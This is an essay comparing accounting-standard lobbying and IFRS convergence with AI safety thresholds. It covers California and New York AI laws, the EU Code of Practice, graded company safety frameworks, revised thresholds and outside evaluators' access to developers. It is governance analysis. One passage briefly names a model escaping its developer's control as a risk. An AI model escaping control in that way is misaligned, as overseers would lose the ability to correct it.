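In *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting*, Ramanna (2007) linked the members of Congress who defended pooling to political contributions from companies that wanted to keep it. He also found that companies were more likely to support the new test if it would give them more room for judgement, for example because they had many business segments or hard-to-value assets. In 2002, at least 189 companies with goodwill had a market value below their book value but recorded no loss on the goodwill.

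Part of this has a more innocent explanation, which is that many people thought spreading goodwill over a fixed number of years was arbitrary. Ramanna accepts that companies may have had both motives. In *Discussion of "The implications of unverifiable fair-value accounting"*, Douglas Skinner doubts that companies lobbied to manipulate their accounts and offers a "more benign explanation". The link between support and room for judgement is harder to explain this way, but that link doesn't show how companies later used the room they had.

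A good defence of lobbying is that companies know things standard-setters need to know. In their point about core deposits, the banks described how they really manage risk, and comment letters improved the joint revenue standard. A board can use such information if it can check it. The claim that expensing options would raise the cost of capital could also be tested, but Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney published their results only after the FASB had given in.

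One inference from the accounting cases is that AI standard-setters could ask for evidence earlier. If a developer objects that a definition would cover harmless models, they could ask it to name the models and supply their test results.

### Drafts and final texts in AI law

The wording of AI laws has changed considerably between drafts, but evidence of who caused a particular change is rare. California's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. The last column of the table shows the definitions both states eventually adopted.

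| | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | The same, plus some models distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developer with the most duties | Anyone who trains such a model | One that has spent over $100 million on computing for such models | One with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
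| People harmed | "Mass casualties" | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Financial damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |

The changes don't all favour developers. New York's limit on deaths and injuries became stricter, and California replaced "mass casualties" with a number. Without the cost test, the final texts also cover models that reach 10^26 operations cheaply, which will matter more as computing prices fall. But they largely spare well-funded laboratories with no revenue, which would have had the main duties under either earlier version.

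The table omits the largest change for cyberattacks. SB 1047 counted attacks on critical infrastructure if a model either carried them out or gave precise instructions for them, and it counted a series of attacks together. SB 53 requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight and that the damage come from a single incident. If criminals followed a model's instructions and caused $600 million in damage to power stations over several weeks, SB 1047 would have counted the harm, but SB 53's cyberattack clause would not. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

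Some earlier changes to SB 1047 followed documented lobbying. In August 2024 its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments in response to industry, and to Anthropic in particular. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not happen. It covered companies that fine-tuned someone else's model only if they spent at least $10 million on the fine-tuning.

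There is no similar record for the change from SB 1047's definition of harm to SB 53's. Between the two bills, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then commissioned an expert report, and either could explain much of the change. In New York, industry groups opposed the original bill, but the stated reason for the amendments was to match California's law. A company that wanted looser wording and got it did not necessarily cause the change.

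The European Code of Practice's list of risks got shorter during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, named six: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, signatories had to assess only four, and the final Code kept that number. Discrimination moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and automated AI research was no longer listed separately.

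Civil rights groups objected to the first of these changes. The Commission had held separate workshops for model developers during the drafting, but that access doesn't show that they asked for the shorter list. The drafters also had a legal reason to shorten it. The AI Act requires systemic risks to be specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

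The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published plans for regulation in the summer of 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three wanted a single body to set standards for a small class of the most powerful models. Their companies would clearly be in that class, and the dispute is about who else would be.

李 reports that the industry authority the three companies are planning isn't expected to include Meta or many open-source developers in its first round of evaluations. They could come under its standards later if their models become capable enough. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed the earlier plan for a body with federal involvement, so he may welcome being left out. But some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, and that open-source developers will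 struggle to help write standards that may later apply to them.

Smaller companies have a similar complaint about the unpublished federal framework. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on it. Developers of open-weight models don't know whether they could submit a model for review. Some observers think leaving these models out helps their developers, who face fewer obligations. Others expect customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

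Both effects are possible, and their size depends on a definition that nobody outside the process can read. The companies that opposed the FASB in 1993 could at least read a draft and dispute it. Under the federal framework, only the few companies involved in the process can lobby over the wording, and the others can object only to the secrecy.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, leaves a similar gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the proposal never defines. OpenAI promises not to burden start-ups, but Khan argues that audits and evaluations would still be a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier group. Whether the proposal protects newcomers or established companies therefore depends on where the threshold is set and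 who pays for compliance.

Khan also warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. She proposes that the body follow the procedure American agencies normally use for binding rules, with public notice, a comment period and reasons for each change.

California's yearly review of its definitions will be another occasion for lobbying. The law tells the California Department of Technology to consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation as far as the purposes of California's law allow. A company that obtained a narrow federal definition could then ask California to adopt it.

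### Thresholds that companies write themselves

AI developers write many of the thresholds that bind them, so they can change those thresholds without lobbying anyone. Daimler-Benz and Cisco never had that option, because a company that dislikes an accounting standard has to persuade the board that writes it or find a politician to pressure the board. In the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta explains how it defines its own thresholds and promises to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate".

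Developers have good reasons to revise their thresholds, since the models and the tests change quickly. But when a developer revises its own framework, outsiders usually see only the new text and the company's explanation. California's law requires large developers to publish that explanation, but nobody outside the company has to accept it before the new threshold applies. The campaign over stock options, by contrast, left a public record of letters, hearings and votes that let researchers work out years later what each side had wanted.

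## What convergence costs in rigor

A developer that writes its own threshold can weaken it without persuading anyone. A common standard is harder to weaken, but it may be less strict, less precise or less well enforced than the best of the rules it replaces. Strictness is how soon a threshold triggers safeguards, so a rule that applies from a 5% success rate on a hacking test is stricter than one that applies from 60%. Precision is how likely two readers are to agree whether a result crosses the threshold. Enforcement is how reliably someone makes the developer act when it does. For example, a speed limit of 30 is stricter than one of 50, and both are more precise than "drive sensibly", but none of these rules slows many drivers if there are no police to enforce it.

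A new standard can be stricter on one item and looser on another. When British companies switched to IFRS, Vodafone's loss of £6.9 billion for 2005 became a profit of £6.5 billion, mainly because it no longer had to expense part of its goodwill every year. British Airways lost nearly two thirds of its reported equity, because British rules had let it disclose pension debts in a footnote and IFRS made it put them on its balance sheet. An investor would not have learned much about either company from knowing which set of rules was stricter overall.

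### Accounts after a switch to IFRS

Researchers can't observe the quality of accounts directly, so they check whether profits are suspiciously smooth from year to year, how soon companies report large losses, and how closely share prices follow the reported figures. These signs can mislead because, for example, smooth profits may only reflect a steady business. The better studies therefore compare each company with a similar one that kept its old accounting rules.

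Barth, Landsman and Lang (2008), in *International Accounting Standards and Accounting Quality*, studied 327 companies from 21 countries that chose to adopt the international standards between 1994 and 2003. These companies reported losses sooner than matched companies under national rules, their profits showed fewer signs of manipulation, and their share prices followed their figures more closely. But Barth and colleagues could not be sure that the standards caused these differences, because a company that changes its rules voluntarily may also have a new reason to be open, such as a plan to attract foreign investors.

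Companies that were required to adopt IFRS did worse. In *Does Mandatory Adoption of IFRS Improve Accounting Quality?*, Ahmed, Neel and Wang (2013) matched companies in 20 countries that adopted IFRS in 2005 with companies elsewhere of similar size, industry and performance, under similarly strong legal enforcement. After the switch, the IFRS companies smoothed their profits more, made more aggressive estimates and reported losses later. They were no more likely than the others to just reach or beat an earnings target, another common sign of manipulation.

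The decline was mostly in countries with strong enforcement. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of IFRS, which left companies more room for choice than the national rules it replaced. An enforcer can punish a company for breaking a rule, but not for choosing the more flattering of two permitted treatments, so stricter enforcement does little to make up for the lost precision. Ahmed and colleagues call their evidence preliminary in the paper's subtitle, and companies may have applied the new rules better with practice.

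German companies allow a cleaner comparison because they could choose the international standards from 1998 and had to use them from 2005. Christensen, Lee, Walker and Zeng (2015) applied the methods of Barth and colleagues to both early and late adopters. The accounts of companies that switched voluntarily improved, while those of companies that waited until they were forced barely did. Both groups eventually followed the same rules, so the difference probably came from what the companies wanted to show investors.

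Another German study comes closer to showing what happens when a common rule replaces a stricter one. Lin and colleagues (2012) followed 150 high-tech companies that had used US GAAP and had to switch to IFRS in 2005. The quality of their accounts fell on all three measures. US GAAP is generally more detailed than IFRS, so this fits the explanation based on flexibility, although the evidence is limited to a small sample from one sector in one country.

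In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail, Leuz and Verdi (2013) divided companies that switched to international accounting standards into two groups. "Serious" adopters also changed how they reported or had new reasons to be open, while "label" adopters changed little besides the name of their standards. The serious adopters' shares became easier to trade, and those companies could raise capital more cheaply. The label adopters gained neither benefit. The pattern was similar whether companies switched voluntarily or were required to.

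An AI developer could also be a label adopter, although this is an inference. It could sign up to a common threshold but keep its old tests, staff and habit of reading doubtful results in its own favour.

### What enforcement added

Many early studies credited IFRS with making shares more liquid, meaning investors could more easily buy and sell them without moving the price. Trustworthy accounts can have this effect because buyers worry less that the seller knows something they don't. But several countries reformed their enforcement around the time they adopted IFRS, so either change could have been the cause.

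Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, separated the effects of adopting IFRS from those of changes in enforcement. Across all countries, mandatory IFRS had little effect on liquidity. The gains were concentrated in five European Union countries that had also made substantial changes to enforcement, including new enforcement bodies.

| | Enforcement improved | Enforcement did not change |
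|---|---|---|
| Companies switched to IFRS | Shares became more liquid | Little evidence of a gain |
| Companies did not switch | Shares became more liquid, to a similar degree | Used for comparison |

The lower left cell is the most informative because if better enforcement produces the same gain without IFRS, the new standards can't have contributed much. Countries with strong legal systems that left enforcement unchanged also gained little, so the gains depended on the change in enforcement rather than its level.

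This result doesn't fit easily with an earlier one. According to *The liquidity effects of IFRS adoption*, Li (2010) found that mandatory adoption lowered companies' cost of equity, but only in countries with strong legal enforcement. Both findings could be right if many of the countries with strong enforcement were also strengthening it. More liquid trading also doesn't rule out the decline that Ahmed and colleagues measured, since a new regulator may reassure investors while companies still use the flexibility the rules give them.

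Companies dropping out of the data may also have skewed some of the evidence. *A missing link?* reports signs that some companies left regulated stock exchanges to escape the IFRS requirement. If the companies with the most to hide left, the average quality of those remaining would rise even if none of them had improved. A voluntary AI standard would have the same problem, because a developer that expected to fail could choose not to adopt it.

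The studies therefore contradict each other less than their headline findings suggest. Companies that adopted the standards voluntarily improved their reporting because they had reasons to, while those required to adopt them saw market benefits mainly where there was new enforcement. Flexible wording seems to have reduced quality somewhat even where enforcement was strong. By analogy, if AI developers agreed on one threshold, they would settle how strict it should be but would still need to work separately on precise wording and enforcement.

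### Competition between standards

Shyam Sunder, an accounting scholar, argues that a single global standard would be undesirable even if countries could achieve it. He described the benefits of letting companies choose between IFRS and US GAAP, first with Ronald Dye in 2001 and then alone in 2011. When one system adopted a new rule, researchers could compare the results with those under the other system. They could also study whether broad principles or detailed rules work better. And each board would have a reason to improve its standards, because companies could switch to the other board's.

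The study by Christensen and colleagues indirectly supports the first of these claims. They could separate the effects of enforcement from those of IFRS only because some countries had changed one without the other. If every country had adopted the same standards and the same enforcement on the same day, nobody could have told which mattered.

The usual objection to competition between standards is that companies would choose the most lenient one, and the boards would compete to provide it. Defenders of competition answer that investors would pay less for shares in a company with lax accounts, which would discourage leniency. This works if investors can recognize lax accounts, but that is harder when each additional set of rules makes accounts more difficult to compare, which is the problem convergence was meant to solve.

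Ramanna and Sletten (2014) found that IFRS became more attractive to a country as more of its economic partners adopted it. A standard can therefore spread partly because other countries already use it, so wide adoption doesn't prove its quality.

The argument for competition is weaker in AI because most of the people who would suffer from a lax threshold aren't the developer's customers or shareholders, so they can't charge it for the risk. Anterola and colleagues add that when thresholds can't be compared, a company can release a model faster while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'. The competitors then feel pressure to match it. Their proposal keeps some competition by letting developers set stricter thresholds than the common one.

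Sunder's objection still applies to a shared *test*. If every developer uses the same simulated network attack, nobody will find out whether a different test would have given an earlier warning. Developers could reduce this problem by running the common test and continuing to publish results from their own tests, although this is an inference from the accounting debate.

### Three developers and one floor

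Three hypothetical developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, use the same hacking test. Each applies safeguards to any model whose success rate on the test reaches its trigger, which is 5% of attempts for Ash, 20% for Birch and 60% for Cedar. They agree on a common floor of 20%. The floor is a minimum of protection, so a developer may set its trigger below 20% but not above it. The table shows each developer's trigger before the agreement and in three situations that might follow.

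| | Before | Only Cedar moves | Ash also relaxes to the floor | No agreement, and all match Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5% | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Birch | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Cedar | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 28% | 15% | 20% | 60% |

If only Cedar changes its threshold, some models gain protection and none lose it. If Ash also relaxes its threshold, the average threshold is still stricter than before, at 20% instead of 28%, but an Ash model that completes the test 10% of the time loses its safeguards.

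How much this loss matters depends on what else an attacker can use. Suppose all three companies sell a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Before the agreement, an attacker whom Ash turned away could go to Birch or Cedar, so Ash's strictness protected its own reputation more than the public. The most capable model that any of the three could sell without safeguards was Cedar's, which could succeed just under 60% of the time. After the agreement, that limit is just under 20%, whether or not Ash relaxes. Nearly all the protection against attackers who can choose among the companies therefore comes from Cedar's change.

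The result is different if Ash is ahead of the others. Say its model reaches 10% in January, and Birch and Cedar get there in July. Under Ash's old threshold, nobody could have used such a model without safeguards until July. Under the relaxed one, they can from January. Relaxation by the strictest company therefore adds the most risk when that company also has the most capable model. Some dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, don't depend on what competitors do.

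Ash might relax its threshold for ordinary reasons. Safeguards annoy customers and block some harmless work, and once a common floor exists, Ash can defend a weaker threshold by saying it meets the industry standard. The developers could guard against this with a non-regression clause, each promising not to use the agreement as a reason to weaken its existing rules. Some trade agreements contain such clauses for labour and environmental law. Applying one to AI thresholds is an inference from those agreements, and the clause would need an exception for thresholds that turn out to be badly designed.

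The last column is the outcome Anterola and colleagues fear if there is no floor. It is a worst case rather than a forecast, but it shows that keeping separate rules doesn't guarantee that the strictest survives. The two middle columns assume that Cedar does what it signed. If Cedar adopts 20% in name but tests its models carelessly, attackers are in about the same position as before.

### How safety frameworks score

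Evidence on the rigor of real frameworks comes mostly from outside graders. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a research organization. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
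|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The scores barely reflect how strict a company's thresholds are, because the graders checked whether a framework contains a commitment and how firmly it is worded, not whether the level is right. A company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. The graders came closer to measuring precision and the promise of enforcement. Precision was poor at all twelve companies, which each scored below 25% on defining the risk they accept in terms that an outsider could verify.

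The marks were low partly because the graders deliberately chose a demanding standard that older industries took decades to reach. Other choices affected the ranking. Meta came out just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's grade is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 changes. A written commitment also doesn't prove that a company will act on it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results.

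The right-hand column is the most useful for harmonization. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most frameworks would therefore become much more rigorous if they converged on the best rule, but would gain almost nothing if they converged on what most companies already do. The accounting boards tried to converge on the best rule in the early years of the Norwalk programme.

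The same scores bear on Sunder's argument. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than the five leading developers got the top mark. G42 commits to annual external audits of its compliance. Naver, a South Korean company, tests its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Letting companies write their own rules has produced good ideas, but the low median shows that they haven't spread. As another explanation for these top marks, Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with weaker models can promise more because they face less pressure to act on their promises.

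### Thresholds that changed

Several developers and one state changed their rules in 2025 and 2026. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's rules line by line. The other changes in the table are described earlier.

| Change | Strictness | Precision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025: removes capability thresholds that were in its draft | Looser | Lower | None that is clear |
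| Google DeepMind, September 2025: stops giving a twofold speedup as an example of accelerated AI research | Unknown | Lower | None that is clear |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: allows itself to weigh a model's added risk against competitors' models | Looser | Lower | None that is clear |
| Anthropic, February 2026: drops its promise to pause | Weaker consequence | Lower | A pause by one company doesn't help if others continue |
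| Anthropic, version 3.3, 2026: rewords its upper biological threshold | Looser on ability, stricter on harm | Higher | The old wording covered models it was not meant to cover |
| New York, March 2026: adopts California's definitions | Stricter on harm, looser for some developers | Similar | To match California |

xAI's draft of February 2025 promised outside testing of its safeguards. In the August version, the company only "may" give outside testers access to fuller versions of what it publishes. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack by the time the final version left them out. The timing invites suspicion, but it doesn't show why xAI removed them.

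Google DeepMind's framework mainly lost precision. The later version replaces two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single threshold that has none. Its threshold for AI research used to describe progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and now refers only to "historical rates". People outside the company therefore can't tell whether that threshold became looser or stricter. It became stricter if staff now have a speedup of one and a half times in mind.

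OpenAI also gave up provisions from an early version of its framework, which set aside staff to look for new kinds of risk and warned that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. When Stelling and colleagues later graded twelve companies' frameworks, nine scored zero on looking for unknown risks, and none scored above 10%.

None of this evidence shows that convergence weakened a developer's threshold. The companies made these changes before any common floor existed, which suggests that separate rules can lose rigor without convergence. Anthropic explained at length that it made its change because competitors had not accepted equally strict rules, which is close to the opposite of convergence. Where xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reason, an outsider can't tell whether they had learned something or wanted fewer obligations.

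New York is the only case in the table where the stated aim was to match someone else's rule, and the result was mixed. Its definition of a catastrophe became stricter, but well-funded laboratories without revenue escaped the heaviest duties. New York also kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, so on that point at least it acted like Ash in the second column of the earlier table.

Standards could also weaken more slowly through thresholds that refer to competitors, as some of Google DeepMind's and Meta's do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the risk, though it would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Under such clauses, one company's lower standard becomes part of the others' baseline, so standards can gradually fall at all of them without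 any agreement to lower them.

The Frontier Model Forum fairly replies that a fixed threshold can penalize a careful company while a careless competitor continues as before. A common minimum would address both concerns better than either approach alone. Companies could still take competitors into account, but only above that minimum.

### Who pays, who looks and who edits

In the accounting studies, enforcement is the most valuable of the three qualities, and it is the one on which AI developers have changed most in recent months. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given such access to six members of METR's staff. OpenAI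 followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The table compares these arrangements with the audit of a company listed in the United States.

| | Financial auditor | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, through a committee of independent directors | Mainly METR's donors | METR's donors for its share, unclear for the others |
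| What they see | Any records they need for the audit | Much of what an employee sees | Whatever each agreement covers |
| Who can edit the report | Only the auditor | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Who inspects the assessor | A public oversight board | No regulator | No regulator |

METR is more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than a financial auditor is. It has a policy of not taking money from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access and computing credits. An auditor depends on fees from the company it examines, which can make it less sceptical. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion of its cash turned out in 2020 not to exist. A panel that Germany had set up in 2005 to examine published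 accounts didn't catch the fraud either.

Besides money, an assessor's ties to competitors matter. OpenAI has let in Goodfire, an assessor partly owned by its rival Anthropic. That stake could make Goodfire a tougher examiner, or give OpenAI a reason to show it less. Elon Musk has gone further and suggested that companies test one another's models before release, including three or four Chinese ones. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn how the other company's model works.

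METR's main disadvantage compared with an auditor is that it doesn't fully control what it publishes, as Anthropic's cuts to the October assessment showed. An auditor's opinion reaches investors unedited, but it is usually a short statement that the accounts are fair, and the evidence behind it stays in the auditor's files. METR's reports explain much more, even after cuts. The important protection is that METR can disclose that a cut was made and still publish its conclusion, so readers who know evidence is missing can give the rest less weight.

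These terms go beyond anything in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic scored 75% on external audits but limited them to checking whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The new access, though, is a private arrangement that the companies chose to grant. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR lacks those examiners' power to order a company to correct a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list includes standards for measurement, a way to tell outsiders about a failed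 check, and a duty to fix what the check found.

Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports and which would make embedded evaluators compulsory for frontier developers. Until such a law passes, each company can decide how much an assessor sees when their agreement comes up for renewal. Even an unpaid assessor therefore has a reason to avoid offending the company if it wants to be invited back.

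### The federal testing centre

Government testers avoid some of these problems, because no company can dismiss them. In the United States, the testing is done by a small division of the Commerce Department, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, citing two former government officials, that officials at the center were asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

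Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it could use. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since.

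There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. Outsiders would struggle to notice if someone had, because the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Congress began asking why in August. ABC News contrasts this with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public and sets national safety standards.

Publication probably matters more here than the reporting line. Politicians put pressure on accounting boards too. The IASB relaxed its rules within days under such pressure in October 2008, but everyone could read the new rule, and researchers could later count the banks that had used it. If CAISSI published its methods and results, other testers could repeat the work and expose a finding that had been softened. While it publishes nothing, the public can't learn from bad results, and a developer whose system does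 well can't use that to reassure anyone.
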